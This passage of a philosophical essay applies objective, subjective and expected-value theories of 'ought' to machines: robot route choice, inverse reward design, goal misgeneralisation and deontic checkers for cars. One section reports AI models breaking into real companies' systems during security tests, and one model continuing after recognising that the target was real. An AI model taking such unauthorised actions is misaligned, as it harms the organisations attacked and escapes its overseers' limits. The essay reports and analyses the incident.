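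The investment example is persuasive about how to design a program, but an objectivist can accept it and say that Mason has described a good decision procedure rather than a standard. Mason's argument needs the further premise that rightness is an instruction to an agent, suited to her situation as far as the instruction's aim allows. An objectivist must reject that premise. Mason does allow that instructions sometimes fail to guide the agent. Suppose someone must press one of three buttons. The first will kill one person. One of the other two will kill a thousand people and the other will kill nobody, but she cannot tell which is which. Under an absolute ban on killing, her only instruction is to kill no one, which she has no reliable way to do. Consequentialism can give her more guidance because it can compare one death with the risk of a thousand.

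### Can the objective rule ever guide anyone?

In 1932 H. A. Prichard argued that if duty depends on facts beyond our knowledge, we can never do our duty for the reason that it is our duty. Later versions of this argument often assume that a theory must be able to guide agents in every case, which objectivists deny. Fox assumes only that a moral theory can sometimes guide someone correctly, and argues that even this is impossible if objectivism is true.

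On his account, a theory guides an agent only if the agent believes that some consideration is a decisive reason to act, and believes this on the grounds that the theory gives. Suppose a man repays a loan because he promised to, and thinks promises matter because God commands people to keep them. Kantianism also requires him to repay the loan, but it has not guided him, because it gives a different explanation of why promises matter.

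Fox then holds that if what we ought to *do* depends on all the facts, so does what we ought to *believe*. On an objectivist view of belief, he argues, the only reason to believe something is that it is true. The grounds Kantianism gives would then not count as reasons for belief, so the man could not believe on those grounds that his promise is a decisive reason. The same would be true of a well-informed consequentialist. If Fox is right, the objective rule could not guide Jill even if she knew John's type and believed she had decisive reason to prescribe B because B would have the best outcome. Fox thinks a view on which "ought" depends on the available facts avoids the problem.

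In *Guided by the Truth*, Whiting replies that an objectivist need not treat truth as the only reason for belief. If cooling air explains why it is raining, it also helps explain why "it is raining" is true. So the cooling air can be a reason to believe it is raining, even if what we may believe depends entirely on what is true. In the same way, a theory's explanation of why a promise is binding can be a reason to believe it is binding.

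Fox also argues that a real reason must be something a person can sensibly weigh against other reasons. It makes no sense to weigh "it is raining" against "the streets are dry" when deciding whether to believe that it is raining. Whiting answers that this requirement excludes too much. A nurse has a reason to give a patient medicine because it will save his life, and another because it will save a life. Both are reasons, even though she should not add them together, since that would count one benefit twice.

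Whiting's reply seems to succeed, because it needs only the premise that the grounds a theory offers are meant to explain why its claims are true. An objectivist could also deny that action and belief work the same way, but Fox argues against this. In the case of the two pills, Jill would be required to believe that she ought to prescribe the pill her evidence favours, but also not to intend to prescribe it. If she met both requirements, she would be irrational. An objectivist who treats action and belief differently has to accept that result, so Whiting's reply has less objectionable consequences.

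### The hidden coin

Logicians met the same problem when they added knowledge to Horty's theory of obligation. Horty and Pacuit devised three puzzles about a coin that one agent places on a table and hides from another. The second agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays €10 and a wrong one pays nothing. The puzzles differ only in the payment for refraining, which is €5, €10 or nothing.

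Horty's 2001 theory compares the agent's acts at the actual moment of choice, when the coin already lies one way up. If refraining pays €5, the correct bet is the only optimal act. The agent doesn't know which bet that is, but she knows it is one of the two, so the theory implies that she knows she ought to gamble. If refraining pays €10, she obviously ought to refrain and take the certain €10, but the theory doesn't require this because the correct bet pays just as much. If refraining pays nothing, the theory implies that she knows she ought to win, although she can't ensure that she does.

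Horty and Pacuit solve the puzzles by treating "bet on heads" as a type of action that the agent can perform at more than one moment. In *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) accept that this solution works, but think it prevents the logic from representing an agent who knows which action she is performing and makes it hard to find a finite set of axioms. They keep Horty's original ought as the objective one and add a subjective ought, which compares acts across every moment the agent cannot tell apart from her own. The two oughts give the following verdicts.

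| Payment for refraining | Objective ought | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | Bet and win | No obligation to bet or to refrain |
| €10 | No obligation to bet or to refrain | Refrain |
| Nothing | Bet and win | Bet, but no obligation to win |

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) report in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* that neither the objective nor the subjective ought implies the other. As the table shows, when refraining pays €5, the agent has an objective obligation to bet but no subjective one. When refraining pays €10, she has a subjective obligation to refrain but no objective one.

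The subjective ought does not fully capture Jackson's intuition, because it still permits Jill to gamble on B or C. The logic can require A only if it includes probabilities.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* adds a belief-based ought, according to which an agent ought to do what has the highest expected utility given the probabilities she assigns. Their example of an anaesthetist misled by a faulty chart shows how the three oughts can require different actions. To put figures on the example, suppose the usual anaesthetic is worth 100 if the patient tolerates it and 0 if he is allergic, while a substitute is worth 80 either way. The patient is allergic, but his chart says that he is not, and the anaesthetist is 99 per cent confident that the chart is right.

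In the objective sense, she ought to use the substitute. In the subjective sense, she has no obligation to use either drug, because she cannot rule out an error in the chart and neither drug dominates the other. In the belief-based sense, she ought to use the usual anaesthetic, which has an expected value of 99, compared with 80 for the substitute.

A hospital investigating the case can use all three verdicts. The objective verdict identifies the drug that would have prevented the harm. The subjective verdict shows that her knowledge did not rule out the danger, and the belief-based verdict shows that her choice made sense given her confidence in the chart. If that confidence was unreasonable, the investigators can criticise it separately. The logic keeps these judgments consistent with each other but leaves open which of them determines whether she acted rightly.

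### Choosing and scoring in machines

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hope that logics of this kind will help people use automated proof to check whether AI systems behave ethically. Konstantine Arkoudas and colleagues had already encoded Horty's logic of obligation in Athena, an interactive theorem prover. Anyone using a checker with several oughts must specify which one it should apply, and the objective ought is particularly difficult for a machine that has to choose.

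Suppose a deterministic machine prescribes for patients like John and receives the same input from both types. It will give them all the same drug, so no program can satisfy the objective rule for every patient. The machine's designer can add a blood test result to its input or specify what it should prescribe without one, but she cannot make its choice depend on information it does not receive.

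The designer can still use actual outcomes to score the machine afterwards, but the result depends on how she scores them. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, half of each type. A machine that always prescribes B does the objectively right thing 500 times and kills the other 500 patients, while one that always prescribes A never does the objectively right thing. The first machine scores higher if the designer counts right acts, but the second scores higher, by 80,000 to 50,000, if she adds up the value of the outcomes. Adding up values over many similar cases therefore favours the choices that the expected-value rule recommends, even though it uses only actual outcomes. A single result is a poor guide, since B cures half the patients who take it.

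None of this shows which standard is correct. A designer who accepts the objective rule has the same reason as an expected-value theorist to build the machine that prescribes A, because it will do much more good. She differs only in saying that each of its prescriptions was wrong. Mason would call B the *best* drug for a type 1 patient and A the *right* one to prescribe without a test. This wording keeps all the information the scorer needs. An objectivist can instead call B the *right* prescription and A the *reasonable* one.

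Mason's usage has the advantage that "right" names the act an agent should choose, as it usually does when someone asks for a decision. But the fact that a machine can use only its own information does not establish that advantage, because it limits the machine in the same way whichever standard is correct. It also limits the expected-value rule, since a machine that cannot calculate the expected values in time is in Harry's position and needs a simpler procedure.

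## Situations the designer did not foresee

A machine can use only the information it receives, and its designer decides in advance how it will interpret that information. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a house by crossing a yard or following the road. The designer expects the ground to be either dry or wet and values the routes as follows.

| Act | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the yard | 10 | 9 |
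| Take the road | 8 | 7 |

Crossing the yard is strictly better in both states, so all three rules choose it. The designer could simply program the robot to do it every time.

### Four failures of foresight

The designer's model consists of acts, states, probabilities and values, and she can make a mistake about any of them. A mistake about the probabilities does the least harm here. She might think rain is rare in a town where it rains most days, but the yard is better by 2 points whatever the weather, so the robot still takes the right route.

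She may also leave out a state. Suppose her table has no column for a trench in the yard, and one morning workers dig one. A robot that tries to cross the yard will fall in and break.

She may also leave out an act. Suppose her map omits a covered passage that would have been worth 12 in dry weather and 11 in wet. Once the passage is added, all three rules exclude the yard. Adding an act can make a right act wrong, but it can't make a wrong act right under any of the three rules, because whatever beat that act is still available.

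Finally, she may apply a value function to a case she never meant it for. Suppose her formula scores routes only by length. If she adds a column for the trench but keeps the formula, the yard still scores higher than the road because it is shorter. Weather records could correct her probabilities, and a better survey could reveal the trench and the passage, but no measurement of the yard would show that the formula leaves out something she cares about.

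In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) give a theory of how beliefs should change as a person becomes aware of more possibilities. They similarly distinguish the discovery of new acts, new consequences, and new links between acts and consequences. If the designer had never imagined a robot breaking, she learns of a new consequence from the trench. If she knew that robots break but gave no probability to one breaking in the yard, she learns of a new link. The theory does not cover a faulty value function, because one of its axioms keeps the ranking of lotteries fixed when a person discovers new acts.

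### The open trench

With the trench included, the table has a third column.

| Act | Dry | Wet | Open trench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the yard | 10 | 9 | −100 |
| Take the road | 8 | 7 | 7 |

On the morning of the trench, the objective rule requires the road, even if nobody knows that the trench is there. The expected-value rule still requires the yard on the designer's original probabilities, which leave no room for a trench. Suppose she now gives the trench a probability of *t* and treats dry and wet as equally likely otherwise. The expected values are

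yard: 9.5 × (1 − *t*) − 100*t*

road: 7.5 × (1 − *t*) + 7*t*.

The yard's expected value exceeds the road's by 2 − 109*t*, so the expected-value rule requires the road once *t* is above 2/109, or about 1.8 per cent. At 1 per cent the yard scores about 8.4 and the road 7.5, while at 3 per cent the yard's score falls to 6.2. The dominance rule permits both routes at any probability, because the yard is better in two states and the road is better in the third.

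If the robot can recognise the trench, only the third column remains and all three rules require the road. The rules disagree only when the robot cannot detect the trench or cannot use what it detects. For example, its camera may photograph the trench while its software, which has labels only for dry and wet ground, labels the picture "wet". Whether the expected-value rule then requires the road depends on whether the robot's evidence includes the photograph, which supports the road, or only the label, which supports the yard. Zimmerman left the same question open about the evidence "available" to a person.

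### Adding and splitting states

The trench removed the yard's strict dominance, but adding a state can never create strict dominance. This is because an act that is better than another in every state on the longer list was already better in every state on the shorter one.

There is one exception for weak dominance. A new state can make one act dominate another, but only if the two tied in every original state. For example, two routes might tie in dry and wet weather, but one might be safer in the new state and so dominate the other.

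Splitting a column can also remove dominance, even if no figure in the table was wrong. Suppose the 9 for crossing a wet yard was an average. In 99 wet yards out of 100 the crossing is worth 10, and in the hundredth a flooded drain makes it worth −90, which gives

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9.

Once the designer separates flooded yards from merely wet ones, the yard no longer dominates the road. Splitting a column cannot create strict dominance, because an act that is better in each part of the column also has a better average over the whole, provided the parts have the same weights for both acts.

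When a designer proves that one act dominates another, the proof covers only the states she listed, at the level of detail she chose. Dominance is useful when she has good reason to think the list is complete, as in a game with fixed rules. It gives much less assurance when people may do things she did not list, as in a yard where anyone may dig.

### Probabilities for new states

The expected-value rule can take account of a new state only if the state has a probability. Bayes's rule tells an agent how to update the probabilities of states she already has in mind, but it doesn't tell her what probability to give a state she had never considered. Karni and Vierø's proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is that the old states should keep their relative probabilities. If the trench gets probability *t*, then for each old state *s*

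*P*new(*s*) = (1 − *t*) × *P*old(*s*).

If dry and wet each had a probability of 0.5 and the trench gets 0.02, they now have 0.49 each. The proposal does not determine *t*, the number the designer most needs. It also doesn't affect the choice of route in the yard example, because the yard is ahead by 2 in both old states, so how she divides the remaining probability between them makes no difference.

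The division matters if the yard's advantage varies. Suppose mud makes the yard worth only 7.5 in wet weather, so that it beats the road by 2 when dry and by 0.5 when wet. If wet and dry are equally likely on trench-free days, the average advantage is 1.25, and the road is better once *t* is above about 1.2 per cent. If nine trench-free days in ten are wet, the average advantage is 0.65 and the threshold falls to about 0.6 per cent.

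Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that becoming aware of a new possibility can reasonably change the relative probabilities of old ones. The designer might think of trenches because she remembers that workers dig them to repair leaking pipes. She may then realise that leaking pipes also make yards wet on days when nobody digs. If she moves from even odds of a wet yard to nine wet days in ten, and gives the trench a probability of 0.8 per cent, the road becomes the right choice. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the odds even, so the yard would remain the right choice.

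A defender can reply that the designer first became aware of trenches, which should leave the old ratio unchanged, and then recalled a fact about pipes, which is ordinary evidence and can change it. This reply saves the principle but weakens it, since people often gain evidence from the same thought that makes them aware of a new state. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory by letting a discovery eliminate states that once seemed possible. For instance, the designer might learn that the clay in this yard always turns to deep mud in the rain, so there is no state in which crossing it wet is worth 9.

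All of this concerns a state that the designer has already discovered. Before release, she needs to allow for states that she has not thought of. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to agents who expect to learn of consequences they cannot yet describe, and it gives such agents both a probability of discovery and a utility for the unknown consequence. In the yard example, the designer could add a column headed "something else" with probability *u*. If she expects the yard to be worse than the road by *L* points on average in that column, she should choose the yard only if

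2 × (1 − *u*) > *u* × *L*.

With *u* at 2 per cent, this holds only if *L* is below 98. She may have grounds for estimating *u* even though she can't describe what it covers. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn which kinds of situation often bring surprises. If she met something not on her list in 4 of her last 200 deliveries in unfamiliar yards, 2 per cent is a reasonable estimate. Estimating *L* is harder, because the surprises she has recorded may be milder than those still to come.

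The dominance rule is almost useless when the decision table has a "something else" column for unforeseen situations. The designer doesn't know what the column contains, so she usually cannot say that one act is at least as good as another there, and neither dominates. She can compare them there only if she has general grounds for ranking the acts, as she might when comparing the same route with and without working brakes.

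### The decision to release

When a robot falls into a trench, an assessor can ask whether it chose the wrong route and whether its designer was wrong to release it. Choosing the route and releasing the robot are acts by different agents, and the designer has alternatives that the robot lacks. She can fit a camera that recognises trenches, test the robot for longer, or not release it.

Suppose trenches in fact block 1 yard in 200, and the evidence available to her supports that figure. A robot that always crosses the yard has an expected value of

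0.995 × 9.5 − 0.005 × 100 ≈ 8.95

per delivery, and one that always takes the road has about 7.50. A robot that crosses except when its camera shows a trench has 0.995 × 9.5 + 0.005 × 7, or about 9.49. The camera therefore adds about 0.54 per delivery. If it costs 0.2, the expected-value rule requires the designer to fit it. A robot released without one should still cross the yard, because at 0.5 per cent a trench is not likely enough to justify the road. So when it falls in, its crossing was right by the expected-value rule and its release was wrong.

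The objective rule can give the opposite combination. Over 1,000 deliveries, the camera loses 200 points in total and saves 107 each time there is a trench. If the robot meets only one trench, releasing it without the camera was objectively right, but crossing that morning was objectively wrong. The dominance rule permits releasing the robot with or without the camera, because the camera improves the total if there are enough trenches and lowers it if there are none.

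A designer who never thought of trenches would calculate that the camera adds nothing. Whether she acted wrongly depends on the version of the expected-value rule. The release was right by her own credences, but it was wrong by the standard of a reasonable designer if, say, the town publishes notices of roadworks and she did not check them. Mason's objection to relying on a person's actual beliefs favours the second standard.

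The designer also decides how much of the choice to leave to the machine. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, use a distinction from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. A situation-action machine follows rules that link particular inputs to particular acts, such as "if at the yard, cross it", so it is rigid in new environments. A choice machine has explicit values for outcomes and selects the act with the highest expected value, so it can work out what to do when circumstances change.

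The advantage depends on the values being right. A choice machine whose formula counts only length will still drive into a trench, even if it understands trenches perfectly. Shulman and colleagues accept this, and argue that very capable machines would need values that fully reflect those of humanity, although people are poor at identifying, by introspection, what causes their own moral intuitions. They also question whether designers can test a machine in conditions much like those it will work in. As a machine becomes more capable, its knowledge and options change, so motives that produced harmless behaviour in tests may later produce catastrophic behaviour.

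### Treating the reward as evidence

In reinforcement learning, a designer expresses what she wants through a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot should treat this formula as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she designed it for.

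Their example is an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to meet grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward function does not penalise. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write down a given reward function if the behaviour it produces *in the training environment* is good by her true standard. In symbols, for a written reward *w̃*, a true reward *w\** and a training environment *M̃*,

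*P(w̃ | w\*, M̃)* ∝ exp(β × the expected true reward of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in *M̃*),

where a higher β represents a more reliable designer. From this the robot calculates how probable each possible true reward is.

Suppose the robot initially considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely to be Alice's true score for lava. The training environment contains no lava, so all three scores lead to the same behaviour there, and the reward she wrote is no evidence for one over another. The robot therefore still considers all three equally likely, even if she gave lava a score of 0.

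Even with this uncertainty, a robot that maximised expected reward would treat lava as harmless, because the average of −10, 0 and +10 is 0, and would drive across it whenever that was quicker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot consider a sample of possible true rewards and choose the path that does best under the worst of them, which here means treating lava as −10. An expected-value maximiser could also avoid the lava if it started with the belief that unfamiliar ground is more often bad than good, but someone would have to supply that belief.

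The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. In the simplest version the robot could identify lava as a distinct terrain. Another version gave it two sensors whose readings always matched in training but differed on lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. In the hardest versions the robot received only a list of 50 numbers for each square, with nothing to mark lava as new.

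Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. With two sensors, the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. All the robots did worse when Alice's reward depended on a program that sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because it often labelled some lava as the target, just as the camera software labels a trench "wet".

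This caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. The worst case also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point, which does not affect expected-value comparisons, and the researchers had to try several choices to find one that worked well. The method cannot recover the true reward unless it is close to one of the possibilities the robot considers. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design (2018)* keeps the central assumption that the designer does approximately well in the training environment. The method therefore helps when a value function omits something, but not when it was already badly wrong in the cases the designer tested.

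### When every prepared plan fails

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used a ranking of harms to address the problem. The group's earlier conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, described a prototype for unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If no plan applies, or one has been tried and failed, it requests new plans from a separate planner, which lists the ethical concerns each plan might violate.

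Each concern has a rank, and violating a higher-ranked concern is worse. The aircraft chooses the plan whose worst violation has the lower rank. If two plans tie, it compares how many violations each has at the highest rank where they differ. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway, and the planner returns three routes.

| Route | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
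| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | A manned aircraft (4) |

The aircraft turns left. In another scenario, an intruder approaches head-on and the aircraft turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The aircraft then turns left, which breaks only the rule about turning right. When the intruder matches that turn too, the aircraft returns to base. In a third scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and must land. It chooses an empty public road over a field with power lines and a field with people. Dennis and colleagues used software to check every order in which plans could fail in the intruder scenario, which took 54 model states, and confirmed that the aircraft always chose the least bad plan still available.

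This method doesn't follow any of the three rules. It compares plans by the worst concern they put at risk, ignoring how likely or severe the violation would be. Suppose turning left is certain to do damage worth −50, while continuing straight has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision worth −1,000,000. The expected values are −50 and −1, so the expected-value rule requires continuing straight, but the aircraft would turn left. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, note that the earlier framework does not address how likely outcomes are.

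Their alternative implements a procedure that Sven Ove Hansson devised. For each possible outcome of an act, the machine checks whether the choice would still be defensible if that outcome occurred. For example, suppose someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses and loses, she can still defend her choice, because she had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If she takes the apple, she cannot defend passing up that chance, so she should toss the coin. When no act is defensible under all its outcomes, the machine chooses the one that is most acceptable across its most probable outcomes. The procedure does not require an exact figure for how much better a holiday is than an apple.

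Both methods need someone to supply the possibilities first. Kolker and colleagues assume that the machine already has a list of each act's outcomes. Dennis and colleagues assume that the designer knows every context in which the aircraft will operate, and the "planner" in their scenarios was a set of prewritten routes. Context matters because the same movement can be harmless in the air and dangerous on the ground. For unknown contexts, Dennis and colleagues suggest that the surroundings might contain a software agent that tells the aircraft what counts as harm there. This would help the robot only in a yard whose owner had installed such an agent.

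The prototype therefore deals with plans that fail in foreseen kinds of situation, which is a narrower problem than a missing state. It also takes the ranking of concerns as given. Dennis and Fisher (2024) later argued in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that collecting values from the people affected does not guarantee that such a system is correct, partly because some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution.

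### Training on the worst shortfall

A machine can meet a situation in training and still learn the wrong lesson if such situations are rare enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner does almost as well as one that goes to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere after release, the mouse may run skilfully to an empty corner, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

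The usual training method maximises average reward over the training mazes. The alternative minimises the largest possible *regret*, which is the shortfall from the best score available in a situation. This approach dates back to Savage's 1951 work.

In the yard example, the two methods can produce different robots. Suppose the robot can see trenches, and 1 training yard in 10,000 has one. A robot that always crosses loses 107 points in that yard and nothing elsewhere, so it falls short of the ideal by about 0.01 points on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.05 points of the ideal, the robot will keep crossing. After release in a district where half the yards have trenches, it falls short by 53.5 points on average. Training that searches for the largest regret would put the robot in front of a trench repeatedly, until it learned to take the road there.

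Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two general results of this kind. They call a situation distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the mistaken goal falls short on the true goal by at least *C*. Scores run from 0 to 1, and training may stop within a tolerance ε of the best possible result. If distinguishing situations make up at most a share ε of training, some policy within that tolerance will pursue the mistaken goal perfectly after release and fall short of the best true score by more than β × *C*, where β is the share of distinguishing situations after release. By contrast, any policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret stays within ε of the best true score after release, whatever the mix of situations, provided they all belong to the space the training method can search.

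The first result does not count against the expected-value rule itself, because a robot that maximised expected value *exactly* would avoid every trench it could see, however rare trenches were in training. The problem arises because real training finds only approximately optimal policies, and mistakes in rare cases have little effect on an average.

The researchers then trained agents in three grid worlds: the maze with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one where the mouse collects keys to open chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, added runs with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10 per cent to produce the intended behaviour in the corner and chest worlds, and about 1 per cent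 in the dish world. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent. The strongest method, which edits levels to make new ones and uses the best possible score for each level, succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero.

Designers rarely know the best possible score. When the same editing method estimated it from the highest score achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest world. High scores there were hard to reach by chance, so the method underestimated how far the agent fell short of the best possible score. When training contained no distinguishing levels, regret-based training worked only if the edits could create some.

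Minimising the largest regret is less attractive when the machine can't tell which state it is in. A robot that can't detect trenches has a maximum regret of 107 if it crosses the yard and 2 if it takes the road. Under this rule it takes the road even if only one yard in a million has a trench, and so gives up 2 points on almost every delivery. The expected-value rule is more sensible in that case. A robot that can detect trenches avoids the problem, because crossing unless there is a trench has zero regret in every state.

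Seeking the lowest score rather than the largest regret would not do as well. Suppose that both routes are worth −200 in a flood. Every policy then has the same worst score, so training on worst scores alone gives the robot no incentive to learn about trenches. The robot's regret in a flood is zero whichever route it takes, so regret-based training concentrates on the trench.

Regret-based training mainly addresses wrong probabilities. It requires that the designer can produce the rare situation in training and that her reward is reliable there. If the simulator can't represent a trench, the training can't include one. Even if it could, a reward that counts only length would teach the robot to drive into the trench.

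### The security tests of 2026

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model's task was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into another machine on a simulated network. Anthropic's instructions stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the environment. A review of 141,006 test runs found six in which a model had broken into real systems.

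The models had therefore been told explicitly that nothing they reached was real, and a realistic-looking target was weak evidence against this, since such tests often include realistic details. The three models later found stronger evidence and responded differently. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it continued. In two of those runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its next step would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clocks showed the year 2026, and never reconsidered. An internal research model worked out that its target was unconnected to the exercise and stopped.

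A table with invented values shows how the three rules apply.

| Act | Simulation | Real, with permission | Real, without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | 10 | −1,000 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *q* is the probability of the third state, continuing has an expected value of 10 × (1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below about 1 per cent. The instructions may well have justified an estimate below that at the start, but not once there were clear signs of a real target. Even for a model that was 90 per cent sure it had permission, continuing would have an expected value of 9 − 100 = −91. Under the expected-value rule, a small remaining chance that the target was real therefore gave Mythos 5 enough reason to stop, whether or not a simulation was the more likely explanation.

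On these values, the objective rule counts every intrusion as wrong from the first step, including those of the model that later stopped. A full verdict would also have to include later effects, such as any repairs the organisations made after Anthropic contacted them. The dominance rule permits continuing as long as either of the first two states remains possible. Adding a state can remove dominance, as it did when Opus 4.7 suggested that the real company was part of the exercise. With only the first and third columns, recognising that the target was real would have left only the third state, in which stopping is better. Adding the second state made continuing permissible again, even though there was little reason to believe that the company was part of the exercise.

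Anthropic and Irregular acted earlier and on different evidence. Neither knew that the environment was connected to the internet, so their model of the test left out a state that mattered. They could have discovered the connection. Anthropic says that measures such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The models also ran without the safeguards that the company applies to its public versions, which increased the harm that a mistake about isolation could cause. By the expected-value rule, that made a check worth doing even if a fault seemed unlikely. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reported the episode as a sign that even leading developers can be caught off guard.

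Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models were doing their assigned task while holding a false belief. This explanation fits the early part of each run, but it fits less well where Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the systems were real. Anthropic also says that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour and that the research model should have stopped sooner. The incidents are weak evidence that newer models behave better, because there were only a handful of runs and the three models faced different tasks. The account is also Anthropic's own, and the company was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it published.

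The instructions set no limits on where the models could search. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. If the prompt had listed the only machines that could hold the hidden information, attacking any other machine would have achieved nothing in a simulation and been unauthorised in reality. Staying within the list would then have been no worse in a simulation and far better in reality, so a model could have followed the dominance rule without estimating the probability that its target was real.

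## The rules in working machines

Two computer scientists at Oregon State University have written programs that apply the dominance and expected-value rules to models of machines. The first uses dominance for self-driving cars, and a later one uses expected value for machines trained by reinforcement learning. Both start from a model that assigns a value to everything that might happen to the machine. The program then finds the optimal acts and checks what they have in common. If every optimal act ensures that a car stays in its lane, the car has an obligation to do so.

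Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish a car's obligations from its mission. The mission may be to drive from A to B, while the obligations limit how the car does so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also distinguish having an obligation from meeting it. The program determines which obligations follow from the values in the controller's model, but the car may break them.

Engineers usually write requirements for such machines in temporal logic, which describes what will always or eventually happen. In that logic, whatever is necessarily true is true, so writing "the car ought to stay in its lane" as "the car necessarily stays in its lane" would imply that the car never leaves its lane. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) gives the example of a car behind a slower one. The car ought to wait, because overtaking means driving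 in the opposite lane and risking a head-on collision. If it pulls out anyway, it ought to get back into its own lane. Horty's logic can derive this second duty because it compares the acts available at each moment, including moments the car should never have reached.

### How the checker finds an obligation

The program represents the controller as a graph. Its nodes are situations such as "on the highway", and each arrow is labeled with an action and a numerical weight. One action can have several arrows, because its outcome also depends on what other drivers do. A path through the graph is a history, and its value combines the weights along it. If each weight is a time to collision, for example, the value can be the smallest weight, which measures how close the car came to a crash.

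The checker first calculates the best and worst values of the paths that begin with each available action. It discards any action whose best value is lower than another action's worst value. It then tests whether every path that begins with one of the remaining actions has the property in question. Suppose the values range from 60 to 90 for braking, from 50 to 80 for coasting, and from 10 to 45 for swerving. The checker discards swerving. If the car stays in its lane on every path that begins with braking or coasting, it has an obligation to stay in its lane.

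Comparing ranges in this way excludes fewer acts than comparing the acts state by state. Suppose braking is worth 90 if the driver behind slows down and 60 if she does not, while coasting is worth 80 and 50. Braking is better by 10 in each state, so the dominance rule excludes coasting. The checker keeps coasting because the two ranges overlap. The checker treats the graph as a single agent, so everything other drivers might do falls within one state. It can miss an obligation that a state-by-state comparison would find, but it can't add one, because any property shared by all the acts it keeps is also shared by the fewer acts that the state-by-state comparison keeps.

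### A highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the checker on an existing design for a controller that lets a car join a highway, cruise and leave. If every car has this controller, no collisions can occur. Their model allowed for a reckless driver whose car lacked it, so a collision was possible from almost every situation.

The checker found that the car had no obligation to avoid collisions, except when it had already given up on entering the highway. The car cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it, even in the next step, and in this logic an agent ought to ensure only what it can ensure alone. It had no such obligation even on the condition that no collision would happen, because the car would still not be guaranteeing that. This follows from the definitions but is odd for a safety tool. Most people would say that the car ought to make a collision very unlikely, and a logic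 without probabilities cannot express that.

In a second version, the car could yield to another car or refuse, and a collision followed only if it refused and the other driver was aggressive. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave yielding enough weight to make it the only optimal act, the car had an obligation not to collide in the next step. When they changed the weights so that refusing to yield was optimal, the car lost that obligation and was permitted to drive aggressively. They also considered an ambulance that might need to leave the highway early. The original model permitted it to do so, but a version with weights that favoured considerate cruising did not.

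The roads and the available acts were the same under both sets of weights, so the obligations changed only because the weights did. The checker can therefore show a designer what a controller's values imply when this isn't clear from reading the weights, but it doesn't show that the values are right. An act consequentialist would say that a car with bad weights still ought to avoid the collision, because the real outcomes are just as bad whatever the weights are.

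### How a safety rule permitted an accident

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules from Mobileye, a division of Intel, for self-driving cars. The rules are meant to ensure that there would be no accidents if every car followed them. They include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and treating right of way as something other drivers give. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated four of the six rules into Horty's logic and left out the two they considered too vague.

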